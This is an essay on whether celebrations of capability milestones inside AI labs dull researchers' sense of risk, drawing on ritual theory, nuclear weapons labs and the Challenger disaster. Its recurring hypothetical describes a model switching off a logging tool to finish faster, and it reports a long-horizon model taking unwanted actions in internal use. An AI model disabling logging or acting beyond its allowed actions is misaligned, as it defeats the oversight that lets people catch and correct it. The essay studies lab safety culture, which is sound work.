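# How Celebrating Capability Milestones Inside AI Labs Affects Researchers' Perception of Risk

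## What milestone celebrations are and how they could change the sense of danger

A capability milestone is an event that an artificial intelligence (AI) lab treats as proof that its system can do something new, such as a record score, a solved problem or the release of a model. A milestone celebration is any shared marking of such an event inside the organisation. Labs demonstrate the new system to staff, announce its test scores, stream the launch and sometimes hold a party. Many labs also warn about their own products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that have published plans for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The same people may therefore prepare a warning and a celebration in the same week. Celebrating could change how dangerous the work looks to them, or how much attention they give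 to the danger.

A hypothetical AI lab has been telling the public for three weeks that its new model will arrive at ten o'clock on Thursday. On Monday, an engineer who tests the model for dangerous behaviour notices that in four of several hundred trial runs it switched off a logging tool to finish faster. She puts the chance that this points to something serious at about 5% and makes a note to read more of the runs. On Tuesday, a colleague shows the whole staff how the model repaired in six minutes a fault that had held up two teams for a fortnight, and people stand up and clap. On Thursday, the chief executive reads out the model's scores on a livestream, staff post the link, and a team leader thanks the testers by name. By the time staff have cake at six, the engineer still hasn't opened the other runs, though nobody has told her to drop the matter.

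### Forms of celebration

The most ordinary of these events is the internal demonstration, where people who each built a part see the whole thing work and managers see what they have been paying for. A benchmark announcement serves a wider audience. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a lab compare models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filled its launch page for the model GPT-5.5 with tables of benchmark scores and advertised "state-of-the-art intelligence at half the cost" of competing coding models. This helps sell the model to customers, but the scores are also the closest thing the team has to a measure of how well it did. Developers often publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, limits and hazards, alongside the model, so the good and bad news can come out together.

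Countdowns and livestreams focus the attention of press, customers and staff on one moment. Before its yearly developer event in September 2026, OpenAI published cryptic posts that in essence told readers to wait and see how it would hit back at its rival Anthropic, according to *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a roundup by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched its model GPT-6 Astra earlier that month with a closed press briefing, which its president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words quoted in the title. OpenAI was founded to pursue AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

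Posts by individual employees put a name to a piece of work, which official channels cannot do. These posts seem to matter a good deal at OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote, "This company runs on twitter vibes" (quoted in Thubron, *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*).

Another kind of celebration is the launch party. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked GPT-5.5 to plan its own, and the model's plan included short speeches and a toast from its creators, according to LatestLY's *Sam Altman Reveals GPT-5.5 Planned Its Own Launch Party for May 5*. Business Insider's *Here's what the scene was like at ChatGPT's exclusive launch party* (2026) reports that the company held the event at its San Francisco headquarters. Such a party is a reasonable way to thank staff, give them a few hours' break, and show newer employees what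 the company values. Because it took place twelve days after the model's release on 23 April, it cannot have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.5. If it changed anyone's sense of danger, that change could only have affected later work.

### Estimate, attention and decision

A celebration might change three things that are easy to confuse. The first is risk perception, a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, such as the engineer's estimate of 5%. The second is safety attention, the time, staff and discussion that an organisation gives to finding and fixing hazards, which in her case concerns the unread runs. The third is the decision to launch, which somebody else made.

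One of these can change while the other stays the same. The engineer may keep her 5% estimate from Thursday to Friday and still read nothing. The same can happen across a whole company. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened, according to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). Those employees may have been very worried about AI in general, but they could not give any attention to a launch they had not heard of. So even if a survey finds researchers as anxious as ever, they may be spending less time on the thing that worries them.

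At least on paper, a company's safety framework governs the launch decision. This written policy sets out which tests and safeguards must be in place before the company trains or releases a more capable model. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies use wording like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Such wording leaves much more room than a strict rule would for the mood of the people deciding to affect the outcome.

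### Four ways a celebration could lower concern

Researchers may infer that a system is safe because nothing went wrong last time and the new scores are excellent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) calls this false assurance from prior success. The idea comes from the study of accidents, where it helps to explain the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. The paper calls the inference logically invalid, which is a little too strong, because a record without accidents is still weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that her lab's methods have a serious hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would have a 2% chance of showing itself in any one launch. Ten launches without incident multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.98 to the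 tenth power, or about 0.82, so her estimate should fall from 5% to about 4.1%. If the risk feels more like 1% after ten launches and ten celebrations, something besides the record has influenced her. Even the 4.1% assumes that the eleventh model resembles the previous ten, and a capability milestone is a reason to doubt that.

The scores add less evidence about safety than they seem to, because most benchmarks measure what a model can do. Even for benchmarks that test safety, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) tells designers to acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee safety against untested risks. A celebration makes the success vivid, so everyone remembers the six-minute repair, while the four odd runs are only recorded in a folder.

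Celebrations could lower researchers' sense of danger by lifting their mood. Psychologists use the term affect heuristic for the habit of judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, so that what feels good seems less risky. But risks and benefits may well rise together, since a model that can repair any program can probably also break one. Launch language tends to merge claims about the two. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra with a slogan that Schoon (2026) quoted in his headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*. "Aligned" means that a model does what its makers intend, and a lab needs quite different tests to establish that than to establish intelligence. An effect of mood should wear off. If the engineer's estimate of the risk is 2% on Thursday night and 5% again the following Wednesday, mood is the likely cause, because a mistaken inference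 from success would persist.

*Loyalty.* The sociologist Randall Collins uses the term "interaction ritual" for a gathering whose shared focus and mood produce group loyalty, energy and objects that the group then defends. These objects can be ordinary. According to the account Willison quoted, OpenAI staff put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers after ChatGPT's success. Shared phrases can have a similar effect. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo writes in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that people at the company often talk about "feeling the AGI", and she presents that belief as essential to understanding its culture.

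This kind of loyalty may not change the engineer's private estimate of the risk, but it makes the estimate harder to voice. If she brings up the four runs on Thursday afternoon, she spoils the day for the people who have just thanked her. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, treats culture as a "permitting frame" that can make it legitimate to question assumptions or refuse to proceed. A celebration could make doing either less acceptable for a while, even if nobody intends it. Colleagues who hear no worry may then conclude that nobody is worried, and start to lower their own estimates of the risk.

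A deadline affects a lab's decision to go ahead and the time left for testing, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. Postponing an announced launch is embarrassing, especially once guests have been invited. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* describes one such case, in which invitations reportedly went out before the safety team had run its tests, though OpenAI denies cutting corners. A company can also set a public date for reaching a milestone. In the autumn of 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September the company declared the target met. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. Three weeks later Altman repeated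 the news in his keynote to developers, as reported in *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026).

### When the milestone frightens people

The same demonstration can have the opposite effect. Someone in the audience on Tuesday might watch the six-minute repair, clap with the rest, and go home wondering what the model could do to a hospital's computers.

Organisations can react this way too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence, which made it good at hard problems, also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model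 to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, without a person directing each step. That finding required stronger safeguards. Two days after the announcement, Brockman welcomed the press to the AGI era.

These are the company's own accounts, and in both the alarm came from use or testing, with no sign that a celebration helped. But they show that a lab can formally raise its assessment of a danger and celebrate the model that poses it within the same week. On balance, a celebration could raise or lower any one researcher's sense of danger, and an average over the whole staff might hide a rise in some people and a fall in others.

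### Rival explanations

If concern does fall at a lab around its launches, the celebration is only one possible cause. Competition is another. GPT-5.5 came out just six weeks after GPT-5.4, a pace that Goldman (2026) read as a sign of how fiercely the leading labs are fighting for business customers. OpenAI executives had already called Anthropic's rise a "code red", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A team under that pressure might skimp on testing even without a celebration.

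Pay is another possible explanation. An employee who holds shares gains from a successful launch, and so has a reason to view the product favorably before any celebration. Self-selection could also produce the whole pattern on its own. People who believe that AGI is worth building are more likely to take the job, and if the most worried employees resign, the average level of worry drops even though nobody who stays has changed their mind. A study would have to follow the same individuals over time to rule out self-selection.

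The effect of celebrations is hardest to separate from that of production pressure, the push from schedules, money or rivals that makes safety work look like delay. This pressure can exist without any celebration. French-Owen's team built OpenAI's coding tool Codex in seven weeks, and in Gizmodo's report of his account, he recalled working until 11 or midnight most nights and on most weekends "because every week counted". Celebrations and pressure tend to arrive together, since the biggest launches get both, so comparing big launches with small ones would tell us little. A better test would compare celebrated and uncelebrated launches that took place under similar pressure.

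### What the available evidence can show

No published study appears to have measured how AI researchers judge a risk before and after a celebration inside their lab. AI safety research mostly studies models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1% studied people, while 93.8% relied on automated metrics. The closest fieldwork seems to be a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation. Their work helps explain how a group comes to share beliefs about danger, but the settings they observed are very different from a launch at a lab.

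Outsiders have recently gained some access to the labs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them will have staff on site for six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The access looks much more restricted than the "employee level" that Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The announced assessments cover the models and their safeguards, but not the attitudes of the people who build them. Barkett and colleagues, who argue that AI labs are drifting as NASA and Boeing once did, concede that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". Their evidence would also fit organisations learning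 under difficult conditions.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Experiments can show that success or a good mood changes judgement, because the experimenter decides who succeeds, but the volunteers' careers don't depend on their answers. Accident investigators can reconstruct who knew what and when, but they start from disasters and so miss organisations that celebrated as much and came to no harm. Former employees can describe pressures that no document records, though those who chose to leave and speak may not be typical. Release records and written policies provide dates and commitments, which may differ from what the company actually did. Surveys can collect many people's private estimates at once, but they usually don't record what happened at work that week.

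Fieldwork, in which an observer spends months among the people concerned, is the method most likely to capture researchers' estimates of danger, attention and decisions together. But the richest studies come from laboratories that built things other than AI, including weapons. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the laboratory that made the first atomic bombs (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that it began as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the edge of their field. He added that the group then accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app, which sets OpenAI apart from weapons laboratories.

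## Ritual and demonstration in weapons and engineering laboratories

Randall Collins's theory of ritual explains in detail how a gathering could change what people in a laboratory are willing to doubt. It builds on the work of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who in 1912 described the religious ceremonies of Aboriginal Australians. Durkheim thought that life between ceremonies was rather dull and that people were busy making a living. When a clan gathered, its members shouted and moved in unison and excited one another, a state he called collective effervescence. He believed that the gathering made them feel stronger, but that they could not see this and credited the strength to whatever stood in front of them, usually an image of the clan's totem. The image then kept some of the feeling alive afterward. In Durkheim's view, soldiers treat a flag in much the same way when they die to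 recover one whose loss would not decide their country's fate.

Collins, in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), turned this into a general model with four ingredients: people are in the same place, a boundary keeps outsiders out, everyone pays attention to the same thing and knows the others are doing so, and they share a mood. Attention and mood strengthen each other, because someone who notices that the whole room is excited becomes more excited, and then finds it harder to look away. A formal ceremony is optional. Collins compares successful and unsuccessful New Year parties. At the successful ones, people spend the last hour or two blowing whistles and throwing streamers at each other, strangers included, until the whole crowd is counting down together. At the others, they have sensible conversations in small groups, greet midnight politely and say they are tired.

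When the ingredients combine well, Collins expects four results. Members feel that they belong together. Each gains what he calls emotional energy, a mixture of confidence, enthusiasm and readiness to act. Members treat the words or objects at the centre of attention as sacred, respecting them and resenting anyone who doesn't. The "Feel the AGI" that OpenAI staff chanted may be an example. Finally, members come to feel that loyalty to the group is right and that attacking its symbols is wrong, so offenders make them angry. Durkheim's example of an offender was a man who denied progress altogether, which he thought people would hear as sacrilege.

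### A hazard raised at a launch

Suppose the engineer with the four odd runs tells her colleagues at Thursday's party that the model switched off a logging tool. She means this as a report about a piece of software, but they associate the model with their good mood and hear her disparaging it. Collins expects a group to defend its symbols against outsiders, and even more fiercely against disloyal insiders. Her warning should therefore annoy her colleagues more than the same warning from a journalist would. This prediction would be worth testing because one would ordinarily expect the opposite, since her colleagues know that she is competent and has seen the runs.

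Timing should matter too. On Monday, before the mood has built up, the same words are an ordinary bug report. How soon they become ordinary again after the party depends on how fast the feeling fades. According to the blog post *Rituals Understood?*, Collins puts the half-life of most symbols' emotional charge at about a week. At that rate, a launch party would have half its effect left after a week and one sixty-fourth after six weeks, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Weekly demonstrations would keep the charge well above zero. If each one adds one unit and half the total remains a week later, the charge eventually cycles between one unit and two. The half-life is a guess, but with any figure close to it, a lab's routine Tuesday demonstrations do more to keep loyalty up over a year than its occasional parties.

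Collins also doubts that rituals work well at a distance. He expects a ceremony held by conference call to leave everyone unsatisfied, and thinks television does better mainly when the camera shows the faces of the crowd. He offers these as hunches because he lacks systematic evidence. If he is right, staff who watch a launch from home should be more willing to criticise the model the next day than staff who were in the room. Collins also finds that forced enthusiasm drains people, so a party they attend out of duty may have no effect, or a bad one.

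The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to AI labs. First, it can become circular. If the engineer's colleagues thank her for speaking up, a defender of the theory can reply that the party must have been a failed ritual, because Collins lists weak solidarity and a lack of respect for the group's symbols among the signs of failure. A fair test would have to rate the intensity of the party before anyone saw how the staff treated her. Second, high-stakes decisions may follow a different logic. In *Ritual, Emotion, Violence*, a volume on Collins's work, David Gibson examined how state leaders decided whether to use force and found that the ritual model only partly explained their decisions. A few executives deciding whether to release a model are probably more like those leaders than like a New Year crowd.

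In the model, the sacred object doesn't have to be a product. A lab could gather its staff every week to applaud whoever had found the worst fault, and everybody would then be angry at a person who skipped a test. None of the four results Collins lists is a lower estimate of danger.

### Nuclear tests at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent years with people whose work led up to a single celebrated event. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco until, at a high school debate, he was surprised to like his opponent, a weapons designer. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, home of one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. He lived for two years in three houses with people who worked at the laboratory, as he told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview, and he joined its singles' group and its basketball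 and baseball teams. He asked each person he interviewed to refer him to others, according to Dreifus (2002) in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, and he taped more than 100 interviews, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. His book, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

In the late 1980s the United States carried out about eighteen nuclear tests a year, at up to $50 million each. Designers competed for places on the schedule, and an elite designer might then prepare for eighteen months. In the final weeks people worked seventy or eighty hours a week and sometimes slept on cots in their offices. In Nevada they put the bomb, which they always called "the device", down a deep hole with instruments that it would destroy, and workers filled the hole in. The team then withdrew to a control room, where they saw the explosion only as needles flickering on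 their instruments. Some hours later the ground usually collapsed into a crater. Many designers felt let down afterwards, as people do when they finish a dissertation. Some went back to look at their craters, and after testing stopped in 1992 a few began camping on weekends at the site, which Gusterson called "their sacred place".

Gusterson argued that nuclear tests turned newcomers into designers as well as developing weapons. Newcomers worked as apprentices until they got a test, and the result helped determine their standing. In his essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, he wrote that "people were tested as much as weapons". When designers predicted how powerful an explosion would be and saw the prediction come true, they felt that they controlled the bomb. According to *Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review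 of his book, Gusterson thought that this feeling carried over to deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

If the designers really took that last step, they were mistaken. A bomb that explodes as predicted is good evidence that its designer understands the physics, but almost no evidence about whether two frightened governments will hold back in a crisis. Yet many Livermore scientists were sure that nobody would ever use their weapons, and MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported that Gusterson was surprised to find they did not fear what they made. An AI lab could make the same mistake. When a model does what its makers predicted on a hard task, the result shows that they understand something about its abilities, but it doesn't show what strangers will do with the model.

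It is much less clear that the tests produced this confidence. One designer, who had protested against the Vietnam War, chose to work on nuclear weapons because he already believed that they would save lives by strengthening deterrence, whereas conventional weapons would actually kill people. Gusterson placed the feeling of control "at a deep unconscious level", where it is hard to check, and told Dreifus that in the end scientists just like to do experiments.

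Gusterson's subjects and reviewers raised other doubts. In a review that shares the title of his book, *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) pointed out that he relied more on interviews than on taking part in the work. His account therefore comes largely from designers who already knew how the tests had turned out. To his credit, he printed fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he had studied. A bomb designer once came to one of his talks in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle in it whenever Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as satire of his treating physicists as a tribe. The serious objection behind the joke is that a nuclear test can be a rite of passage and still be a sound way to find out whether a design works.

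The Technology Review critic, who had also written about nuclear workers, wanted more judgement from Gusterson and accused him of hiding behind theorists for whom there are only competing versions of the truth. This criticism matters for the study of risk because anyone who claims that the designers worried too little has to say how much worry the facts called for, which Gusterson didn't do.

The end of testing was something like a natural experiment. Livermore had insisted for years that it could not vouch for ageing weapons without exploding some of them, and only one employee, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. At a meeting in May 1993, a laboratory director conceded that the weapons could be kept reliable without tests if the funding stayed the same. Within a decade the laboratory had reversed its position and persuaded its staff. On a later visit, designers told Gusterson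 that they had great confidence in the weapons, thanks to new experiments, supercomputer models and agreement among themselves. He also saw a banner announcing that the new programme was working. Confidence had survived the loss of the ritual that was supposed to sustain it. The new equipment may have justified that confidence, or the confidence may have depended on the funding.

In 1996 Gusterson said that the test ban had split Livermore by generation, with the older scientists still convinced that real explosions were necessary. This fits the ritual theory better, because the older scientists had been through the rite. But they had also seen the most designs behave unexpectedly, so they may have known more.

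### Los Alamos after Trinity

People can react very differently to watching similar successes. Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen nuclear explosions above ground. One found the explosion spectacular and interesting. Another was stunned, and felt a heaviness that grew into lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons, although he had seen a smaller explosion than the first man from the same distance. By the 1980s, tests took place underground, and scientists watched needles in a control room instead of feeling the heat and the shock wave. Watching an AI demonstration is more like watching those needles, since people looking at a screen feel no physical threat from what the model can do.

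The best-known mixed reaction followed Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who watched the test, recalls that everybody had parties afterwards. He sat on the end of a jeep and beat drums, while his colleague Robert Wilson sat moping. Wilson told him that they had made a terrible thing, and Feynman objected that Wilson was the one who had got him into it. Feynman explained his own good cheer by saying that they had started for a good reason, and that working hard towards a goal is a pleasure, "and you stop thinking, you know; you just stop."

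On this account, months of absorbing work had already stopped people thinking, and the party only revealed it. Yet Feynman had thought hard about one kind of danger. Some time before Trinity, people at Los Alamos learned that workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that purified the uranium, were handling it in ways that could set off a nuclear reaction. Feynman went there and memorised where everything stood. The army wanted secrecy, but he insisted on explaining the physics to the staff because he thought people could not follow safety rules they did not understand. The engineers then redesigned the plant. Feynman attended closely to the hazards of making the bomb but, by his own admission, had stopped considering the bomb itself. An AI researcher who carefully fixes a model's faults could likewise fail to consider what the model is for.

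Feynman became afraid later. Soon after the war, he sat in a New York restaurant and worked out how many of the buildings around him a bomb like Hiroshima's would have destroyed. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy to bother. Anyone who had questioned him at the July party and again that winter would have found that he thought the danger was much greater the second time, but by then he also knew what the bomb had done to a city.

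Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, seems to have had both reactions within minutes. He later described exhilaration that the bomb had worked and relief that he would not have to go and investigate a failure. He is also famous for telling J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory, "Now we are all sons of bitches," although the American Institute of Physics says only that he "is alleged" to have said it.

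Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, had left before there was anything to celebrate. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, quotes him as saying he resigned when he learned, in late 1944, that the Germans had given up on the bomb. A summary of his interview in the Digital Commonwealth archive adds that the authorities nearly blocked him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

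That order may explain a strange gap in Wilson's memory. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him as saying he would like to think he could have walked away when Germany was defeated, but that the idea "simply was not in the air" and he knew of nobody who left. Yet he also remembers an intense discussion about why they were still building the bomb, so there were doubts. Feynman thought Wilson was the only one still thinking on the day of the parties. He evidently had not heard about Bainbridge and, like Wilson, believed their colleagues were more united than they were.

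These are old men's memories, though, and should be read with caution. Feynman gave his version in a 1975 talk, thirty years after the event, and had surely told it before. By then everyone knew about Hiroshima and the arms race, which made Wilson's gloom look wise and the drumming look foolish. If the bombs had never been used, Feynman might have forgotten that Wilson was sad. The memoirs are good evidence that reactions to Trinity differed, because the witnesses gain little by inventing that, but they are weak evidence of how many people were worried or how much.

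### Experiments and displays

Trinity was a real experiment, since the people who built the bomb did not know whether it would work, but many impressive demonstrations are not. The British sociologist Harry Collins (not Randall Collins) distinguished experiments from displays in a 1988 article in *Social Studies of Science*. People who run an experiment don't know what will happen and may find that they were wrong, while people who put on a display are already confident of the result and arrange the event so that an audience can see it.

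His example was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board in 1984. The board moved spent nuclear fuel around the country by rail in strong containers called flasks, and the public was uneasy about it. In front of cameras, the board drove a diesel train into one of the flasks at a hundred miles an hour, and the flask held. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said that people had refused to take the experts' word and had wanted to see it done, and that if this didn't convince them, nothing would.

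The engineers learned little from the crash because they had expected the flask to survive. Viewers learned less than they probably thought, because they saw one flask in one kind of collision, which did not show how a flask would withstand a long fire or a fall from a bridge. The crash was meant to spare them from having to trust engineers, but they would still have had to ask an engineer whether it was the hardest test.

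The demonstration of the six-minute repair raises a similar problem. Suppose the presenter tried the model on five faults beforehand and chose one that it had fixed. If the model can repair 60% of such faults, the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 99%. If it can repair only 30%, the chance is still about 83%. The audience would very likely see a successful repair either way, so the demonstration hardly helps them tell a good model from a mediocre one. Only the presenter knows about the failures. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that "distance lends enchantment", because a piece of science looks more decisively right, or wrong, to people further away from the work.

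A benchmark can start as an experiment and later become a display. The team that first runs it learns something new, but the result is already known by the time the chief executive announces the score. Staff who hear the score only on the livestream see just the display.

Collins also described the experimenter's regress. Scientists cannot tell whether a failed replication refutes a finding unless they know the replication was competent, and they can argue about that forever because good experimental work depends on skills that nobody can fully write down. The engineer's four runs are open to the same argument. A colleague who wants the launch to go well can say that the test was badly designed, and he may be right. A pessimist can dismiss a clean result on the same grounds, but just before a launch most people in the building would rather find a fault in the bad result.

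### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough*, a chapter by the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), describes how Americans' doubts about the accuracy of nuclear missiles varied with their distance from the technical work. The people who designed and tested the guidance systems had moderate doubts, because they knew how the accuracy figures were produced. People who were committed to the missiles but had no hand in producing those figures, such as managers and military users, were the most certain. Critics and supporters of rival weapons had the most doubts. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, made an election issue of missiles that he thought nobody had properly tested. On a curve running from insiders to outsiders, doubt starts at a moderate level, falls and then rises. The dip is the certainty trough. MacKenzie meant the curve as a sketch of a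 pattern, not a plot of survey data.

AI researchers build the models, run the tests and see the failures, but each produces only a small part of the knowledge about a model because a large lab divides its work. A researcher is therefore on the near side of the trough, with the guidance engineers, on one subject and a committed user on the others. The engineer who read the four runs knows how shaky the safety results are but may take the coding scores on trust, while the colleague who built the coding tool may do the reverse. Executives and sales staff are in the trough on almost every subject.

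Livermore fits MacKenzie's pattern, even though its designers produced the knowledge and were still sure of themselves. They had doubts about their own subject. One senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. The designers were most certain about deterrence, where the knowledge came from other people. Gusterson told Caldicott that most people he met in the laboratories around 1990 did not know that the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the United States to negotiate an end to the arms race, and that one warhead designer flatly denied it.

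A celebration could move more staff into the "certainty trough", where people who rely on a technology but did not test it have the fewest doubts about it. Everyone hears the results but not the failed attempts, so staff who might have asked a tester what went wrong may trust the results instead. If so, confidence should rise most among those who work furthest from the test and hardly at all among those who ran it. A lab could check this with a short anonymous questionnaire.

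### Judgements before and after the event

Gusterson is the closest this literature comes to a case in which someone's fear was known before and after. He went to Livermore afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about nuclear war. By 2002 the dreams had stopped, and he told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' sense of ease. Yet he had never designed a weapon or waited in a control room for his own test. If his explanation is right, living among calm people was enough to calm him, without the experience of a test. The Soviet Union had also collapsed in the meantime, which may also have eased his fear.

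Nobody seems to have asked the designers to put a number on the risk of nuclear war. With about eighteen tests a year, a researcher could have asked each designer, a week before a test and a week after it, for the chance of one in the next ten years. If the estimates had fallen only after successful tests, success would be the likely cause, but if they had also fallen after failures, the weeks of shared effort would be a better explanation. Ethnographers have reasons to avoid such questions, which can make a frank conversation feel like an examination and would have missed most of what a test meant to the designers. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether made-up rituals bias people towards their own group, but their volunteers were not long-time colleagues. Gusterson's findings about the meaning of nuclear tests are consistent with the designers' estimates of the danger falling,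 staying the same, or already being low when they joined.

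## What accident investigations found about success and warning signs

After a disaster, investigators can often recover dated papers in which engineers judged a danger before anyone knew the outcome. Gusterson had no such papers at Livermore. The fullest collection concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. After earlier flights, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had written down what they found wrong with the booster rockets and why they thought it safe to fly again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these papers for nearly ten years, and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made the phrase "normalization of deviance" famous.

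### How burnt seals became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint between the cases against the burning gas inside. The designers expected hot gas would never touch either ring. Doubts began in 1977, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. When engineers pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing rocket, the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches instead of closing more tightly. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, recommended a redesign and in 1979 drafted a memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design.

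In November 1981, on the Shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings that sealed the booster joints. It was the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in that kind of joint, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup ring might fail once the joint opened. They moved the joint into NASA's most serious category, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the ship. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so an official signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the sixth flight. He later told the Commission that staff had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

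In February 1984, a Space Shuttle flight returned with two burnt O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held in a laboratory test. The margin was about the thickness of a sheet of paper. NASA concluded that the damage was no reason to delay future launches. It now accepted erosion up to a set depth, although the designers had thought erosion would never happen.

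A safety check was probably making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks, and early in 1984 they raised the pressure to detect leaks more reliably. A Marshall engineer and a Thiokol manager both concluded that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the ring. Engineers had found burning in the joints between the cases only once in the first nine flights, but the Commission's table shows traces of hot gas on those joints six times in the next fifteen.

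*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), an article on how Vaughan reached her conclusions, describes a sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The Shuttle then flew and returned safely, and that success became a precedent for accepting the next damage, which might be a little worse. Nobody had to make a single decision to fly for years with seals that burned.

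The engineers saw the flights one at a time, without the trend that is visible in hindsight. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that flights without damage often followed one with damage, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in conditions so unusual that they did not expect to see it again. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the joint was behaving as predicted. Colleagues could interpret the AI engineer's four odd runs in the same way. If the next model never switches off its logging tool, they will think they have fixed the problem. If the five models after that all do it occasionally, they will start to see it as normal model behavior.

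### People who followed the rules

Thirteen months into her research, Vaughan checked the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. She had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct and until then thought she had found one. The Commission and the press had given the impression that NASA's managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule, and she had believed it.

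In 1985, after extensive damage on one flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight that year. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had been done, but to the commissioners the waivers sounded like ignoring a ban. Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for parts throughout the Shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

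Vaughan also found that managers and engineers had mostly agreed. The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s last launch had themselves prepared the earlier charts that classed the damage as acceptable. Their training had taught them to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. The reviews did little to correct their judgment, because each level passed a shorter version of the analysis to the next. The lowest level spent a day arguing over thick packets of charts. By the top level, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and people there heard the conclusion without the doubts. She calls this structural secrecy, to distinguish it from individuals hiding things.

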